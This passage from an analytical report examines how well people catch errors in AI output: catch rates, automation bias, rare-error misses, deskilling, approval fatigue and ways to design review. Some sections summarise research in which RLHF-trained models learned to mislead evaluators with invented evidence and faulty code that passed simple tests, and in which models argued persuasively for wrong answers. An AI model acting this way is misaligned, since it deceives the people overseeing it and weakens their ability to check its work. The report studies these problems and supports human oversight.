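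Other physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases. The group given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% and got the leading diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases.

These scores appear to average over all six patients, including the three for whom the advice was sound, so they are not catch rates. If scores fell only in the three cases with flawed advice, the drop in those cases would be twice the overall 14.4 points, and physicians would have been right roughly 62% of the time despite the bad advice. With the researchers' adjusted difference of 18.3 points, the figure is about 54%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so these estimates include physicians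 who never saw the bad advice. Those who did read it probably did worse.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Every physician received flawed recommendations for three of the six patients, and half also saw warning signals about how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. Those who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because no group received only sound advice, the trial cannot show how much of the harm the warnings removed.

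Wrong advice can make professionals less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support helped greatly, but incorrect support pushed their accuracy below their unaided level. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect output more often than specialists do.

### Members of the public

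People accept some wrong answers even when checking them would take only seconds. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

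In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions on their own, and another 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one to the rest, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. As reviewers, they had a catch rate of about 20% and a false rejection rate of about 7%.

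People without ChatGPT got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who could use it got 71.0% right when ChatGPT's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the answers available to them were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer without reasoning about it.

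Shaw and Nave tested time pressure, then incentives and feedback, in two further experiments. A limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate but did not make them follow wrong advice more often (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit). Paying 20 cents per right answer, offering a chance in a lottery and giving immediate feedback together raised the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still followed most of it. Over the whole project, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

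People also become less willing to admit that they don't know something when they can consult an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, participants with access to AI were right 10% of the time, and their average confidence was 76 out of 100. Those without it were right 28% of the time, with an average confidence of 30.

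When participants stood to gain or lose 10 cents on each answer, they asked for AI advice less often, and those with access to it were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. That was still well below the 33% for people without AI at the same stakes. The advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, it appeared on the screen automatically, and without money at stake the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

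Trusting the model was more reasonable than these results suggest. Participants had no film to check against, and an assistant that is usually right deserves some trust when the user knows nothing about the question. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that stronger models answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments measure how people respond to bad advice when they cannot tell it is bad, which is a worse situation than most users face most of the time.

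*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn which AI systems to distrust. Participants discussed five questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, with an AI advisor. In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the advisor argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with the others. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and was very sure of. The table gives the share of participants it talked out of that answer.

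| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Participants received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad advisor only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance. Even so, people were more easily persuaded of right answers than wrong ones. In the first four discussions without feedback, the advisor won them over 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer they disagreed with, and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one.

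The researchers had instructed the advisor to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things, which ordinary assistants are not told to do. A message that only named the wrong answer, with no discussion, changed far fewer minds (16% to 19% without feedback). The feedback result matters most for a council, because a clerk who sends a letter to the wrong department may hear about it within days, but one who approves a misleading summary of a housing file may never find out.

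### Comparing the experiments

The table lists the experiments that come closest to measuring a catch rate. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that people corrected, rejected or resisted.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of outputs that were wrong | Time | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, mostly intermediate | One third silently, one third visibly | About 8 minutes taken per silent error | 39% of silent errors |
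| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Half | About 5 minutes available per assertion | 49% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 | Not stated | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 238 members of the public | About half | No limit | 20% of those consulted |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment, no feedback | Students | All, for the advisor that was always wrong | Up to 5 minutes per discussion | 52% |

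Averaging these figures would be misleading because the tasks differ too much. Correcting a program is harder than rejecting an assertion, and participants who keep an answer they already believed haven't had to find an error. The catch rate also depends on how easily a person can check the answer, as Zhou and colleagues found when participants judged models' answers to sums, anagrams and geography questions.

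In all five experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in a system that someone had tested and chosen to use. The council's system misroutes 3% of its letters, and none of these studies measured how many errors reviewers catch when errors are that rare. Frequent errors may keep reviewers suspicious, in which case they would catch a smaller share in the workplace. The drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 after a single correct job suggests this, but six people are too few to be sure.

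Participants had plenty of time. A physician in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of twelve and a half minutes per patient, and a programmer had about five minutes for one line of code. A clerk with 1,000 letters a week would need more than 16 hours to give each one a minute. But participants had little reason to try hard. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking.

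Professionals at work also have advantages that the experiments removed. They know their own files, can phone a colleague and may lose their job over a bad mistake. But they read far more output, for months rather than an hour, and most of it is correct. The best evidence on specialists judging material from their own field comes from the radiologists, who still missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The physicians in Pakistan worked from written descriptions instead of examining patients. The experiments with the public mainly involved people with no special knowledge of the question, so they are a better guide to how residents will treat a council's chatbot than to how its housing officers will treat a draft.

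### Whether review improves on the system alone

Review can be useful even when the catch rate is low, since catching 40% of errors is better than catching none. But reviewers also reject correct outputs and may replace them with wrong ones.

The figures from Kaufman and colleagues illustrate this. Suppose programmers review 1,000 assertions, catch 49% of the wrong ones and falsely reject 26% of the correct ones. They replace each assertion they reject with their own, which is right 80% of the time. The table assumes these rates stay the same however good the system is.

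| | System right half the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 255 | 51 |
| Outputs that reviewers reject | 375 | 283 |
| New errors in the replacements | 75 | 57 |
| Errors after review | 330 | 108 |

The same reviewers remove a third of the poor system's errors but slightly increase the number of errors in the good system's output. Of the 283 outputs they reject from the good system, 234 were correct. To reduce a good system's errors, reviewers therefore have to reject very few outputs or replace them with work that is better than the system's own.

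In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that pooled the results of 106 experiments measuring the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, which is usually considered a small effect. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

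Results also varied by task. Combinations did worse on decisions, such as classifying an image or making a diagnosis, and better on creating things, such as text, although only about one result in ten came from creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most involved narrow systems, and the AI's output was often a single label or score. The findings therefore apply more to a person approving a letter sorter's choices than to a person editing a chatbot's draft.

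Doctors using a general-purpose model have shown a similar loss. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model must have rejected some of its correct diagnoses or asked questions that didn't elicit them.

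Later work is more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and other studies suggesting larger gains when doctors receive training or the model is built into the way they work. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists using a narrow system found more cancers without raising more false alarms, though the trial did not measure how many of the system's errors they caught.

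These averages measure accuracy, and an organisation may want a person involved for other reasons. If a reviewer catches one error that would have led to a tenant losing their home but misroutes three parking complaints, the council is better off even though accuracy has fallen.

### Fabrications that passed review at work

The best-documented failures of professional review come from court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and ChatGPT invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the brief citing them without checking them. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and in June 2023 the judge fined the lawyer, his colleague and their firm $5,000. Courts in many countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings, although invented cases are among the quickest errors to check.

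Academic reviewers also miss invented sources. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 fabricated citations in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, after scanning more than 4,800 papers. Several experts review each submission, but they mostly judge the ideas and experiments, and few would look up every reference.

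These cases show that fabrications get past professionals, but no one can calculate a catch rate from them because the total number of fabrications is unknown. A lawyer who notices an invented case deletes it before filing and has no reason to tell anybody, and fabrications that nobody notices are not counted either. If 100 fabrications turn up in published work, reviewers may have caught another 100, for a catch rate of at most 50%, or another 9,900, for a rate of at most 99%. A rising number of cases does not show that review is getting worse, since lawyers and researchers are also using AI more.

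Individual cases can show how an error got through. In the autumn of 2025, West Midlands Police in England supported banning fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Its intelligence report mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The report went through the police force to the group of local officials who advised on safety at the match, and the ban went ahead. The chief constable first told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI, then corrected this in January 2026, writing that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot. Several people had handled the claim, and checking West Ham's past fixtures would have disproved it.

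## Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers often miss errors they have the skill to find, such as the invented football match. Psychologists had studied most of the reasons long before chatbots existed. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, their attention drifts, they rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and they lose skills they no longer practise. With a general-purpose model, they also face errors that read just like correct work.

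### Rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12%. At least one of the six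 found each of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and all six found seven of them, so most of the cancers were visible to someone who expected them.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. The six radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them, which Evans and colleagues argue should have made them less careful. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports similar results for specialists who read cervical cancer tests and for newly trained airport screeners.

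Much of the effect comes from how much evidence people demand before they report something. Suppose a council clerk checks 1,000 letters, 30 of which the system has misrouted. The clerk's suspicion averages 0 for correctly routed letters and 2 for misrouted ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A clerk who questions every letter above 1 catches 25 of the 30 misrouted letters but also questions 154 correctly routed ones. After a week of false alarms, the clerk may raise the threshold to 2, which reduces the false alarms to 22 but catches only 15 misrouted letters.

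The clerk is as good as before at telling the two kinds of letter apart, and makes 37 mistakes in total instead of 159. Raising the threshold makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but not if missing an eviction notice causes a tenant to lose their home.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ measurably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

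Feedback after every decision made the shift larger, probably because people kept learning that there had been nothing to find. This makes review processes harder to design, because people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed feedback to learn that an AI advisor was usually wrong.

Reviewers are also more likely to miss rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game about finding illegal items in luggage, in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Clerks who are good at spotting parking complaints in the Housing pile may therefore overlook a rarer error, such as an eviction notice in the Parks pile.

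When a system improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but this seldom cancels the improvement. If clerks miss 60% of 30 errors, 18 remain. If a new model makes only 15 errors, but the clerks trust it so much that they miss them all, 15 remain. The residents are slightly better off, although the council now pays for a review that catches no errors.

### How far this applies to text and code

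Most of this research concerns pictures, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested a task closer to office work. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1%. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which software that blocks most attacks leaves the person worse at noticing the rest. However, spotting a malicious email is a different task from spotting a false statement in a summary.

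For code, the only evidence is a hint from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants seemed less watchful after a single correct job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Deciding whether to accept one suggested function is a different problem from reviewing changes to several files after an agent has run commands and revised its plan.

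When reviewers check prose, rarity could even have the opposite effect and lead them to flag too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they would previously have left out. A clerk who checks for misleading summaries might likewise start objecting to harmless wording as misleading summaries become rare. The clerk would then wrongly reject more summaries while staying just as vigilant.

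Rarity can also lead several reviewers to make the same mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who label medical images under similar conditions can all become reluctant to report a rare cell. Adding more people may not cancel out these shared errors.

Some reviewers sensibly stop checking when errors seem too rare to justify the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when a check is worthwhile. If checking a document takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, a full check saves time only when more than 4.5% of documents contain an error (27/600). In the paper's test, an AI reviewer that was given the error rate nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched near 4.5%. The test included no people, but a person who has seen months of correct documents has the same reason to stop. However,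 people can only guess the error rate, and the errors they miss make it look lower than it is.

### Loss of attention

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made an unusually long jump. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour. Supervising an AI agent is a similar task, because hours of harmless file edits may precede the one command that deletes a database. A clerk checking a letter can reread it, but the agent's command may take effect while the supervisor is looking away.

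Attention can drift even when people set their own pace. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for some participants and on half for the others. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets.

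This explanation and the one based on thresholds may both be right. Dewis and colleagues gave participants no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that people raise their thresholds less without it. Dewis and colleagues also relied on participants' reports of their own thoughts and could not control when participants' minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

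An inattentive reviewer is hard to recognise from outside. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded physiological signals while people supervised the coding agent, but the signals varied too much from person to person to be a general sign of poor oversight. People who found an error did tend to pause more without typing. Participants' confidence was no better a guide, since they did not adjust it even after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out.

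### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. Researchers call accepting a machine's wrong advice an error of commission, and missing something the machine did not flag an error of omission. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999. Participants performed a simulated flight task, and some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The instruments were always right, but the computer was only usually right. People with the computer missed events it did not flag and followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

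In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them from health care. In the studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Wrong advice does harm partly because people who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to judge the evidence in light of it. Reviewers overlook what the machine missed for a different reason, which is that marking suspicious places draws attention away from unmarked ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an experiment with videos of bowel examinations in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked the growths.

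In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists read mammograms after an AI system had read them. The radiologists missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of these, the system had missed it too, which is consistent with errors of omission, though the 32 cancers may simply have been harder to see. In the other 13, the system had marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark.

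Those 13 cases show that people can also trust machines too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with AI help. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. A warning to be more sceptical would have reduced how often wrong advice misled them, but it might also have made them adopt correct advice less often.

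### Loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice its supervisors need. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but the person now gets little practice. The first supervisors of an automated plant can take over because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will lack that experience.

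Suppose the council's system drafts every housing decision for five years. The officers who review the drafts learned the rules by writing decisions themselves, but a new officer learns them by reading drafts that are nearly always right. When a draft misapplies a rule, the new officer may not sense that anything is wrong.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

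The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other changes could explain it, because the clinics did not assign patients at random to the periods before and after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

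A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had similar software, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom performed few examinations in the last phase.

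The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. A moderate loss also remains possible, since the trial's margin of error includes a fall among the experienced doctors to about 23%.

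If the drop in the Polish study was real, a change in how the doctors looked at the screen seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years. That would still matter to a council, whose clerks would be in the Polish doctors' position whenever the system was down. Bainbridge's larger worry, about people who never learn the work, concerns effects over years, and neither study tested it.

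### Fluent text and slow checks

When people write badly, their mistakes often come with other signs of haste, such as muddled sentences and missing dates, that make a reader suspicious of the facts. A language model writes an invented date as smoothly as a real one, so reviewers lose that clue. Research cited by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi found that people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

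Without such clues, the reviewer has to check the substance, which can take as long as doing the work. Being suspicious doesn't help much if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to check it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and showed them its two best answers. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion got the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

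The researchers wanted human help with these questions because the model was unsure about them. A council that sends its hardest cases to a clerk could face the same problem if the clerk also finds them hard.

A model's explanation of its answer does not necessarily help a reviewer judge whether the answer is right. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* saw explanations along with the AI's answers. Whether an explanation showed a correct understanding of the question predicted whether the answer was right with 76% accuracy, and whether its reasoning was coherent did so with 72% accuracy. But the teams' trust depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. An explanation may also leave out what led the model to its answer, so even a sound argument does not prove that the model followed it.

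### Errors that persuade

Training on human judgements can make a model's errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages or the computer programs it wrote. After the model's training, they approved more of its output, although it was no more accurate. The share of incorrect output they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

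The researchers had not trained the models to deceive, but the reward depended on approval, so a convincing wrong answer received the same reward as a right one. On the reading questions, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming tasks, they wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people usually tried. The figures may not hold for current systems, because the models were small, the evaluators were in a hurry, and developers now also train models on results that a program can verify. Models still have an incentive to be convincing even when wrong if they are writing prose that no program can verify.

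Reviewers who suspect an error often ask the model about it, and this can leave them more convinced of the wrong answer. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When the consultants checked its facts, pointed out flaws or disagreed, the model often defended its recommendation with further arguments and data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Their study does not establish how often such responses lead professionals to a worse decision. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues did measure whether people changed their minds, but they used an advisor they had instructed to be persuasive.

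Models can also back down and agree with a user who is wrong. Whether a model stands by its answer or changes it is therefore weak evidence of whether the original answer was correct. A housing officer who doubts a date in a draft will learn more by checking the file than by asking the system whether it is sure.

### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply several of these ideas to agents in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires.

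Many agents stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, so the user gets used to approving them and stops reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. These interruptions can be frequent. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The person giving permission is often also waiting for the job to finish, and every refusal delays it.

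A careful supervisor would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate does not prove fatigue. It would be more worrying if supervisors spent less time on each request as the requests became more complicated.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that show parts of this process. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also described the work as tedious and said they struggle to stay engaged. Another study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, which the paper calls initial evidence. However, writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent, and developers' reports of boredom do not measure how many errors they missed.

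The claim that supervision itself causes a lasting decline is an inference from these findings and Bainbridge's argument. So is the feedback loop that the paper calls "potential", in which tired supervisors approve plans that are easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more such plans, which people examine even less. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports one link in this loop by showing that rewarding approval can produce more convincing errors, but it did not test whether supervisors get worse over time.

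Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers adapt. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did better later in the session, but researchers told them what they had missed. A supervisor who approves a harmful command may not hear about it for weeks. To test the central claim, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work and compare how many the same supervisors catch in their first month and after a year.

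## Setting up human review: what to check, how much and by whom

An organisation setting up human review of a system's work has to decide which outputs to check, how long to spend on each and who will check them. It can compare the options in advance if it knows the system's error rate, the share of errors reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs they reject.

### What it costs to check everything

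Suppose the council's system routes 10,000 letters and sends 5% of them to the wrong department. A clerk reads every letter, catches 40% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correctly routed letters. Of the 500 errors, the clerk catches 200 and misses 300, so the residual error rate is 3%. The clerk also rejects 475 correctly routed letters, which is more than two thirds of all rejections. Someone has to check the rejected letters again, and the 3% rate assumes that this second check always finds the right department.

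The council then switches to a better model that misroutes only 1% of letters. Because errors are now rare, the clerk becomes less watchful, and the catch rate falls to 20%. Of the 100 errors, 80 remain, which is 0.8% of letters. Residents are much better off, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the better model, since the error rate would be 1% without review. The clerk now reads 500 letters to catch one error instead of 50, which takes more than eight hours at a minute per letter.

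Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. Review saves time overall only if the average error costs more than:

reading time per output / (error rate × catch rate)

The threshold is 1/(0.05 × 0.4) = 50 minutes with the old model and 1/(0.01 × 0.2) = 500 minutes with the new one. False rejections raise it. If each one takes five minutes to sort out, the old model's threshold rises from 50 minutes to 62. A misrouted parking complaint that takes up 15 minutes of a clerk's time doesn't justify full review under either model, but an eviction notice that could make a tenant lose their home justifies it under both.

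The council should therefore sort letters by the harm an error could do before deciding how many to check. It can't leave this sorting entirely to the system, because a system that misclassifies an eviction notice as a parking complaint will also label it low-risk. A search for words such as "eviction" or "court" would find many of these letters without relying on the system's classification.

### Referring doubtful cases and sampling the rest

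If the system gives each letter a confidence score, the clerk can read only those with low scores. Suppose the 30% of letters with the lowest scores contain 70% of the old model's errors. The clerk then reads 3,000 letters containing 350 errors and catches 40% of those errors, or 140. That is 28% of all errors (0.7 × 0.4).

| What the clerk reads | Letters read | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct letters turned down | Letters read per error caught |
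|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 475 | 50 |
| The 30% with the lowest confidence | 3,000 | 140 | 360 | about 130 | 21 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 480 | about 48 | 50 |

Referral catches 70% as many errors as full review for 30% of the reading. The clerk could also spend the time saved reading more carefully. If three minutes per letter instead of one raised the catch rate to 60%, the clerk would catch 210 errors, slightly more than with full review, in slightly less time. But even a perfect clerk would miss the 150 errors in letters the system was confident about, because nobody would read those letters.

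Checking a random sample removes few errors, but it can show whether the confidence score still works. The system makes errors on about 2% of the 7,000 letters that the clerk doesn't normally read, so a random 300 of them should include about six errors. If a careful check finds 20, the system has probably begun to make mistakes with high confidence scores on some new kind of letter. The sample needs a more thorough check than ordinary review, because a clerk who misses 60% of the errors would report less than half the true error rate.

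Full review makes sense for the few letters where an error would be disastrous. Referral suits the bulk of the work if the confidence score is informative, and sampling suits everything that people otherwise leave unread. If the confidence score is no better than chance at predicting errors, the 30% of letters with the lowest scores will contain only 30% of the errors, and referral will do no better than a random sample of the same size.

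The council also has to choose which part of an agent's long record to read. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, errors usually entered early, and the log often already contained evidence against them. A reviewer should therefore check the plan before the agent acts on it, and later compare the agent's claims with what its tools returned. Wang and colleagues also favour a written contract that fixes the goal, acceptance criteria, permissions and budget before the run starts, but they have not tested this by rerunning the tasks.

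### How much review two similar systems needed

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested referral by confidence on 16 agents. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. The agents answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a human reviewer.

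The researchers used half of the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it. Their measure covers the agent and the reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of reviewed cases

The target was a reliability of at least 76%, and the lower end of a 95% confidence bound had to meet it too. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

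Thresholds worked less well for some other agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so the researchers found no usable threshold short of sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with review of 10.9% of cases, but this was too close to the target to pass with statistical confidence. Even perfect reviewers could not have changed that, because they would have seen so few of its cases. A better confidence score also didn't always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the first half of the cases, and Qwen had the better confidence score. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target.

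No person reviewed any cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, and calculated how far that share could fall before each arrangement failed. The minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught about 40% of errors. If reviewers caught 40% too and rejected nothing that was correct, then based on the published figures, about 67% of Sonnet 5's reviewed cases and about 79% of GPT-5.4's would end up right. Both would fall just short of their minimums, but this estimate is rough because it combines results from the two halves of the cases.

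A target of 76% is also low. The results imply that about 16% of the answers Sonnet 5 gave without review were wrong, which is more than one in ten of all its cases. The ranking of the two agents is useful to a buyer, but a hospital would need a much stricter target and would have to measure its reviewers' success rate instead of assuming one.

### What organisations do in practice

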